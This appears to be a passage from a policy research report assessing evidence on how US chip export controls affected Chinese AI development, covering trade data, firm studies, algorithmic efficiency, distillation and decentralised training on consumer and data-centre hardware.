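*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition* (2026), a conference study, looks at benchmark scores. Its one-sentence public overview says that performance gains followed each phase of restrictions on Nvidia chips, but gives no sample, comparison group or figures. The gains alone are weak evidence about the restrictions' effect, because American models were improving too. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. A better test would be whether the Chinese lag grew or shrank after each rule, but Epoch's measurements of the lag begin in 2023, after the first controls,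 so they provide no baseline from before the controls.

### Trade in chips and chipmaking tools

Customs records allow a stronger test, though of trade rather than AI. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly export data from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compares products covered by the American rules with other products and destinations, across 32 customs codes for chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment.

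Researchers found that the rules cut American chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have. The effect on AI chips alone could be much larger, because they share customs codes with ordinary processors that the rules never restricted. The estimate therefore gives little support to critics who call a ban a mere tax. Nvidia's chips also come mostly from factories in Taiwan, and many never count as American exports. Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales of chips and equipment to China fell. Another reason for caution about the 21% is that American chip exports to China had begun to decline in the second half of 2021, a year before the main rules.

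American exports of chipmaking equipment to China showed no significant change, while those of the other exporters rose by 66%, or more than $11 billion a year. European exports more than doubled. Chinese factories may have been replacing American tools, or stocking up before Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own limits in 2023. Either way, the American rules didn't reduce the total amount of equipment reaching China in these years.

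### Why studies of Chinese companies disagree

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a 2007 American rule on goods that China's military might use affected the companies that lost access to those goods. The draft rule covered 77 product groups, but officials removed 18 after a review, which left a natural comparison group.

Two other studies cover the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company almost anything subject to American export rules, and officials usually refuse. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined listed companies' accounts, and the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) examined their patents.

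| Study | Restricted group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of the 59 product groups controlled in 2007 | Importers of the 18 groups left out | R&D spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 companies on the Entity List | About 2,100 similar unlisted companies | Revenue down 58%, staff down 33%, assets down 36% |
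| Cao and colleagues | Up to 182 companies on the Entity List | Unlisted companies in the same sectors with similar patent records | Patent applications down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |

All three designs try to identify a cause. The first two results can easily both be true, because a company that loses its foreign parts may sell less and spend more on research. In the 2007 case, affected importers' sales fell by about 3% while their research grew. The Entity List is also a much harsher measure, since it covers far more goods and may frighten off customers as well as suppliers.

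The loss of revenue is probably weak evidence of how listing affects China's largest AI companies. Before listing, the average company in Albertson and colleagues' sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) and 640 employees, so the sample can't include any company the size of Huawei. They found no effect on solvency, but they included only companies that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, which excludes any that went bankrupt in the first year.

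The two patent studies are harder to reconcile. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline came from companies that had previously invented things with Americans. Among the other listed companies, patenting rose overall, though not significantly among those already filing patents that year. This makes sense, because companies have a reason to invent a replacement when they lose an imported part, but losing American partners leaves them with fewer inventors.

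However, another American policy may have caused part of the decline. The China Initiative, which the Trump administration launched in 2018, made research with Americans harder just as the Entity List was expanding. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the initiative cut yearly citations of affected Chinese researchers by 6%. Cao and colleagues allow for changes that affect a whole sector, but their test of the role of American partners has no separate term for unlisted companies with such partners. They could therefore be attributing to the Entity List a decline that all companies with American partners suffered.

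The studies also count different patents. Liu and colleagues include utility models, a lesser type of Chinese patent often used for small improvements, while Cao and colleagues count only inventions. This can't fully explain the difference in results, since Liu and colleagues also found an increase in inventions that the patent office later approved. Their R&D results are less secure, because when they matched each restricted company with a very similar one, the rise in patents was still statistically significant but the rise in R&D spending was not.

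Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers on the Entity List that found more innovation after listing, the opposite of the World Bank result, so the difference between the two policies does not fully explain the conflicting findings.

The most relevant finding for AI chips may be about domestic suppliers, the position Huawei and CXMT are in today. In the 2007 case, Chinese suppliers' patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, but this was an increase of only 0.07 patents per supplier per year, from about 0.02. The estimate may also be too high, because Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from 2014 invoices, and companies that had invented a good substitute by then were more likely to be suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a similar but modest rise in patents in the fields that supply the sanctioned fields, and a decline in the fields that depend on the sanctioned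 ones.

So export controls probably push Chinese suppliers to invent more. But a patented invention may still be far from production, and neither study measures how much the suppliers went on to produce.

### Computing power in academic papers

Soon after the first chip controls, Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* warned that the controls would hit Chinese AI researchers first. Published papers show no obvious sign of a shortage. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language research between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, and multiplied that number by the chip's rated speed.

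Of the papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution, 30.4% were in the top fifth for computing power in their year, the highest rate of any country in the comparison. These papers were about one and a half times as likely as the average paper to be in the top fifth.

The sample is incomplete because only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and researchers who couldn't get enough chips may never have published. The Chinese figure includes papers by companies and papers with foreign co-authors, and an author's address doesn't show who owned the chips or where they were. The data may also understate American researchers' access to GPUs, because those who test a closed model over the internet often report none. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese researchers have more reason to run open-weight models on their own machines.

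More importantly, "high-compute" refers to a modest amount of computing power here. The median paper in 2025 used the equivalent of four A100s, and over the whole period 95% of papers used no more than the equivalent of about six H100s. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A university can get a handful of chips through old stock, legal purchases or a small reseller, even under controls that make it very hard to assemble thousands. The study suggests that ordinary language research in China has continued on competitive hardware, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese university could train a large model.

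The 30.4% covers all six years together, so it isn't a before-and-after comparison either. Splitting the papers at October 2022 would be more informative. Citations would be a poor measure of the harm, because Chen and colleagues found that computing power explains less than 1% of the variation in papers' citation counts.

### The missing study of training compute

No difference-in-differences study of training compute itself appears to exist. The closest is Epoch AI's comparison of 49 language models developed in China with 60 developed elsewhere. Epoch included only models that were among the ten largest in their group at the time, and warns that it may have missed more Chinese models than others. The comparison shows a trend for each group, but can't separate the effect of the controls from other differences between the groups.

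Liu and colleagues note that export controls usually cover a few specialised products, which makes a credible comparison group hard to find. They had one only because officials drafted a list and then shortened it. The AI chip rules covered every developer in China at once, which left no unaffected Chinese developers to compare. American developers had far more money to spend after ChatGPT, and some may have received chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China, so the rules may have affected them too. Few developers in other countries train models large enough to compare.

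It is also unclear when the shortage began. Chinese companies could still buy the A800, and later the H800, until late 2023, so a study that dates the shortage from October 2022 would compare two periods in which good chips were available.

Secrecy makes the data less complete. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the controls gave owners further reason to hide their systems, especially any with smuggled chips. Their database covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing power. If the controls made developers more secretive about their largest training runs, the missing reports would look like an effect of the controls on training itself.

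A comparison within China might work better. Researchers could compare companies that owned many A100s in October 2022 with companies that owned few, but only five companies had 10,000 or more. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access may allow a second comparison, because it should hurt companies that rent chips abroad more than those that own chips at home. Researchers would need to know how much computing power each company rents, and the companies don't publish that.

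## Studies of whether better algorithms replace chips

A chip limit restricts how much compute a developer can use to train a model, but developers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result. If methods improve fast enough, a developer with a fixed number of chips can keep building better models. However, developing those methods may take a lot of chips, and some methods may save much compute only in very large training runs.

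### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a training method needs for a given result. Researchers usually estimate its growth by choosing a level of test performance and tracking how much the compute needed to reach it falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects such estimates, whose central values range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The best-known estimate is 3-fold, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 64. The essay's author guesses 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

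The ranges are so wide because few developers publish their training compute, and comparing a single pair of models can give an implausibly high rate of progress. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with much less compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

Experiments give slower rates of algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to larger runs. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models with public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026) pooled four earlier estimates.

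The table's last column shows the lag recalculated with each rate, based on the twelvefold gap between Colossus 2 and the Ulanqab site.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Lag from a twelvefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 15 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 14 months |
| Best-known estimate in Epoch AI's list | 3-fold | 13 months |
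| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 9 months |

The tenfold rate implies a lag closest to the seven-month average Epoch has measured for Chinese models. This is weak support for the tenfold rate, because rented chips and copying from American models also shorten the lag.

### What it costs to develop a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured the compute used to develop 36 methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They include the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and ways to split a model across chips and to calculate with 8-bit numbers. For each method, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

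Nine of the methods took almost no compute. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so testing them didn't require training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once, in one case the equivalent of almost 500 H100s. For the other 27 methods, compute per method grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing speed per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed with limited compute. A cap of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of them, as would capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

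That seems right for published methods. The experiments in all 36 papers used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have run them all in under four weeks.

The finding that eight H100s would have been enough for half of the methods is less certain. Only 23 of the 36 papers gave enough detail to work out their hardware. Nine of the other 13 used so much compute that eight H100s at 40% utilisation would have needed between almost eight months and almost four years. The methods that used less compute also tend to be older. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 used over 6 × 10²² FLOP, at least 1,600 times as much as the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer.

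If the trend continues, the median new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. Few universities could supply that many chips, but 1,000 H100s is less than a thousandth of the computing power China had within its borders at the end of 2025.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories. The omitted computing could be very large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D computing other than final training runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, that buys over 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a thousand times the total for Barnett's 36 methods. Even if only a small share of that went on testing new methods, it would far exceed Barnett's total. However, Barnett points out that researchers short of chips would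 run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

A laboratory with few chips might also hire more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on AI companies to estimate how easily researchers and compute replace each other. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is 0 when extra amounts of one input are useless without more of the other, and well above 1 when either can largely replace the other. When they counted all research compute alike, they got 2.6, which suggests that extra researchers can make up for missing chips. When they counted only how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of the largest models, they got about 0.

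Whitfill and Wu warn that both results depend on simplifying assumptions. Developers' accounts fit the second result better. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory that can't run large-scale tests can't identify those ideas.

### Gains at small and large scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes methods that save compute in runs of any size from methods that save it mainly in large runs. To test this, the researchers trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They compared how many steps the old and new methods needed to reach the same error. If the new method needs half as many, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse.

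| Method | Expected to need large scale? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps values in a steady range | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares fewer words | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

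FlashAttention, which uses a chip's memory more efficiently, barely changed the number of training steps but cut training time by a fifth in the smaller model and a third in the larger one.

These results support only part of the paper's argument. A developer with very little compute can benefit from some new methods, but the combined gain from those methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they were not really independent of scale. The two methods that should need large scale improved with size, but neither showed a compute saving. Their scores for the larger model look wrong, because both methods ended with a lower error than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

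The claim that the biggest savings require scale therefore rests on the paper's review of older studies. In that review, the Transformer accounts for a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts models, the type DeepSeek builds, account for a 7- to 11-fold gain. The paper's own experiments were too small to include mixture-of-experts models.

Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence. An earlier study had estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to trace that gain to particular methods. In small models, the methods they tested reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 when combined. Multiplying the methods' separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

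Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, grew with the size of the run. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target increased. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text multiplied the gain by 3.7, and all the other methods together multiplied it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as little as 20-fold.

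The 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the figure applies to runs more than 100,000 times as large. The measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Compared with the LSTM, each year's larger Transformers look more efficient even if nobody has improved the Transformer itself.

### Why such methods favour large developers

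Suppose one developer can use 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and another can use 10²⁴. A new method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three at every scale triples both developers' effective compute, so the larger developer still has ten times as much. But if the saving doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, it might be threefold for the small run and sixfold for the large one. The old method would then have needed 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the two runs, a twentyfold gap. Gundlach and colleagues' totals imply that the saving grows slightly faster, by about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

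The smaller developer also gets the sixfold saving once it has ten times as much compute, so the time by which it lags need not increase if its chip stock keeps growing. But if a chip limit freezes its stock, it never gets that saving. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs.

The compute an algorithm saves can also depend on the scale of training. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that mixture-of-experts saves more as the compute budget grows, and predicted a saving of over sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and matches a conventional one with 6.1 billion, on less than a seventh of the compute. DeepSeek trained V3 with over 300 times the 10²² FLOP in the 2025 prediction,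 so export controls didn't keep it from the method's benefits, though a researcher with a few gaming cards is much more likely to miss them.

Other savings shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters. The best were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. A 2026 follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, modified one of them and got a speedup of 20% to 30% at the larger size. The speedup grew with longer training. A method that seems to favour small developers may therefore work for large ones after a small change.

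Better training data may help small developers most. In Patel and Han's experiments, which went up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text collection with the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 training method with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15, much less than the 44 expected if the two reductions multiplied. Anyone can download the text collections.

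Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from mediocre text. They also think the saving of 3.7 understates the value of better training methods. Many of those methods were designed to keep very large runs stable and fast, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. They made it possible to use more chips, so a developer who can't get more chips gains little from them.

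### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher model. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation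 appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic had earlier accused three of the six companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported.

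Chinese officials had already answered similar complaints. The Chinese embassy called an April complaint from the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to action against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, Just Security reported.

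Distillation probably does little for pre-training, since even 30 billion tokens would be only about 0.1% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Post-training needs far less text, and a few thousand good answers can make a difference there. Distillation therefore probably explains more of how Chinese models learned to reason and write code than of how they learned language.

Unlike a published training method, distillation helps followers more than leaders. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, although it can distil its own models into cheaper ones. Distillation can therefore narrow the gap in a way that shared methods can't, but a developer that relies on it needs someone else to keep training stronger models, and needs access to them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up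 over time as American companies get better at detecting the practice (in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

### Catching up with a moving frontier

Critics of export controls have long argued that better software makes weaker chips good enough. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20 chips using mixture-of-experts, 16-bit numbers and software that spreads a model across many chips. But the number format came from Google and the software from Microsoft, and American developers use the same techniques on faster chips.

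Whether better methods defeat a chip limit therefore depends on whether the limit is meant to keep a developer from reaching a given capability or to keep it behind its rivals. Suppose a developer can never do a training run larger than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute. If methods improve threefold a year and work equally well at both scales, the restricted developer can match Grok 4 after about three and a half years. It would take less than two years if methods improve tenfold a year, and almost nine at Patel and Han's rate. But if xAI adopts the same methods, it will still have 50 times as much effective compute, even if it never buys another chip.

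A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can accept algorithms that reduce the compute needed for a given ability, as long as its own developers keep their lead in chips and learn of new methods about as soon as the rival's developers do. Such algorithms are a bigger problem for a government that wants to keep everyone from gaining a dangerous ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute, and that limits would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

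Better algorithms could weaken the American remote-access rule of November 2026, which has a threshold of about 760 H100s. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then three years from now a cluster just below that threshold will be able to do what takes about 20,000 H100s today.

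## Open-source training on consumer and scattered hardware

A gaming graphics card does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI chip, but more slowly and with less memory, so export rules need a threshold to separate the two. Projects that use cards below the threshold are not subject to the rules, but they still compete with everyone else for chips and memory. Most also start from a model that a large developer has released.

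### How the rules treat gaming cards

When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its chip rules in October 2023, it adopted three tests, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: a chip's total processing performance, its performance density (that score divided by the chip's area), and whether the maker designs or markets it for data centres. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, the strictest controls cover data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is high enough, but cover gaming chips only if they score at least 4,800.

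Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card, scores about 5,300, a third as much as an H100. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Restricts Shipments of GeForce RTX 4090 to China, Other Countries* reports that it was the only consumer product on Nvidia's list of newly restricted chips. The restrictions covered shipments to China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023) calls the card a "perhaps unintended casualty". The Bureau had created a licence exception for consumer chips above the limit, described in Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), but exports of the card to China were still due to end on 17 November.

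Chinese buyers had more warning about controls on the RTX 4090 than about those on data-centre chips. On 23 October, the US government told Nvidia that the controls on chips such as the A800 and H800 applied immediately (Export Compliance Daily, 2023, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*). The notice covered only data-centre products, and Nvidia reportedly used the remaining weeks before the RTX 4090 ban to rush those cards to China (Law, 2023, *NVIDIA Rushing RTX 4090 Shipments To China Before US Export Ban*).

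Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has about a tenth fewer cores and scores about 4,700. Unlock Blockchain reported that the company had consulted American authorities while developing it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had recently warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it could still do AI work, new controls would follow "the very next day".

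Nvidia did the same with its next flagship, the RTX 5090, which scores about 6,700. The version made for China, the RTX 5090 D, scores just under the limit of 4,800. Because the limit is fixed while the best cards get faster, the Chinese version was about a tenth slower than the best card in 2023 and almost 30% slower in the next generation. The lost speed is a nuisance for someone with one card, and the restriction is much milder than the limits on data-centre chips.

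Some people in China have tried to reuse discarded hardware. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) tested the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia built for mining cryptocurrency and slowed down for other work. Xing changed software to avoid one of the slowed instructions, which made the card's 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times as fast and some language models over three times as fast. The card has only 8 GB of memory, so it suits small models. Xing estimates that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 of them in one year, and thinks the true number is higher. Even 37,000 of the cards would have a lower combined rated speed than 2,000 H100s.

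### What small projects pay for chips

*Orion-100B*, Cruz's account of a training run by the company Macrocosmos, gives rental prices from mid-2026. A machine with eight of Nvidia's B200s cost about $50 an hour, and a single A100, a chip from 2020, cost as little as $1.25. Because the A100 is slower, it cost more per H100e, at about $4 an hour compared with about $2.70 for the B200. A project that can afford only old chips therefore pays about 50% more for the same computation.

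The three companies that make HBM also make the memory in gaming cards, so the HBM shortage probably makes those cards more expensive too, even though they don't use HBM. The size of the increase is hard to estimate.

Export controls probably don't cause high prices outside China, since they leave more chips for other buyers. They raise prices abroad mainly when Chinese companies rent computing power there instead, and ChinaTalk estimates that those companies rented only about 5% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic more likely explain the 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026. Nobody appears to have measured the two effects separately.

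The controls raise prices inside China, because anyone who wants a restricted card has to pay a smuggler's markup or settle for a slower card.

A 30% price rise leaves a project on a fixed budget with 23% less computing power. If training methods improve threefold a year, the project makes up the loss in about three months. If prices doubled, catching up would take between seven and eight months.

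### A thousand gaming cards

Suppose that 1,000 people with RTX 4090s want to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the precise 16-bit mode used for training, each card has a rated speed of about 165 × 10¹² FLOP per second, half the speed on which its export score is based. At 30% utilisation, the calculation is:

*1,000 × 165 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 4.95 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second*

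*3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 4.95 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 67 million seconds, or 2.1 years*

DeepSeek needed about two months with 2,048 H800s. The group would need about 8,600 cards to finish in 90 days.

Even two years is probably optimistic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) measured utilisation in a real training run over the internet, mostly on consumer and workstation cards. Utilisation was 24% overall and about 20% in the parts of the model that volunteers helped to train. At those rates, the 1,000 cards would take between 2.6 and 3.2 years, which is several times the longest run that makes sense when methods keep improving.

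Memory is another obstacle. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so just storing V3's 671 billion parameters as 8-bit numbers would take 28 cards. Training requires several times as much memory, because the cards also have to store the corrections calculated for the parameters. A single card therefore couldn't train the model, even with unlimited time.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, takes far less computing. One RTX 4090 at 30% utilisation could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens in under three hours, using a method that saves memory by adjusting only a small part of the model. The 1,000-card group could fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens in about a day and a half, ignoring delays from slow links.

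Large developers see similar savings. DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 for less than $300,000, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). That is about a twentieth of what training V3 would have cost at rental prices. People who only want to fine-tune can usually use cards they already own, so a ban on new cards would take years to affect them.

### Training over slow links

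*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train one model in many places. A large company can link its own data centres, or a community can pool its machines over much slower internet connections. In ordinary distributed training, the machines exchange their corrections after every batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange for a model the size of V3 would take eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

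A method called DiLoCo, from 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. It works as follows:

1. Every machine, or group of chips in one place, starts with the same full copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for a set number of steps.
3. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find its total change.
4. The machines compress these changes and send them to one another.
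5. Each machine averages the changes and applies the result to the old copy. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

In the original experiments, the machines could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut the data they sent 500-fold.

Compression further reduces the data that machines exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which machines shared their changes to the model's parameters every 30 steps. They divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine kept the changes it hadn't sent and added them to the next round's. In each round, the machines trained for 20 minutes, then spent an average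 of 70 seconds on the exchange.

That 70 seconds seems too short for the links the paper describes. With 20 participants, each had to download about 37 GB from the others in every round. This would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, but about 75 seconds at 500 megabytes a second, so "megabits" may be a mistake for "megabytes". If so, the participants had data-centre connections, which few homes have.

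DiLoCo reduces the communication needed for training but not the arithmetic, which increases when a run uses many machines. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight hurts the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run on 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as one in a single data centre. A project short of chips therefore needs more of them if it spreads training over many sites.

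Every participant must also have enough memory for the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight B200s. Cruz objects that at $50 an hour, "almost no one can join".

Macrocosmos and Pluralis, the company behind Agora, instead give each machine only a few of the model's layers. The machines pass intermediate results from one to the next, so small cards can help train a large model. Without compression, each transfer in Pluralis's model would be 671 megabits, which takes several seconds to send on a fast home connection. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be compressed 100-fold without losing information.

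### The main public runs

The table shows one early run, INTELLECT-1 by the company Prime Intellect, and three from 2026.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware in use at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 135 B200s in 17 groups |
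| Pluralis-8B, June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 volunteers' machines and 44 of Pluralis's own |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in five US data centres |

Three of the four ran entirely on data-centre chips. Covenant-72B used by far the most compute, and anyone with the right hardware could join. At least 70 participants joined during the run. They earned rewards through a blockchain, and software checked that each participant's changes improved the model.

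Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%, but Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Covenant-72B was trained with a little over half as much compute, probably because its training text was better. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls it a model "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024".

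Earlier decentralised models were much weaker. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, scored 24.2%, although Lidin and colleagues tested it while the project was still under way. The methods have therefore improved a lot in two years, but the best result is still far behind the leading open-weight models of 2026.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it is only a test of the system. Macrocosmos stopped training after about two days to save money, when the model had been trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. While training, it ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one data centre.

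Pluralis-8B comes closest to the idea of volunteers training a model on their own cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines joined the run, which continued smoothly as they came and went. Its training error stayed close to that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster, though slightly higher. However, the pool was small, with a combined rated speed of about 40 H100s.

Pluralis itself supplied much of that computing power. Its machines for the first and last parts of the model had 30% of the pool's rated speed, and it ran 20 more machines for the middle. If those 20 were as fast as the others, Pluralis supplied more than half of the computing power.

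Half of the volunteers' machines had over 500 GB of RAM, far more than a typical gaming computer, so many were probably rented or workplace servers. Machines with RTX 4090s or 5090s made up 55% of the total over the whole run, but only about 40% of those taking part near the end. By then the most common GPU was the L40S, a data-centre chip whose export to China the 2023 rule restricts.

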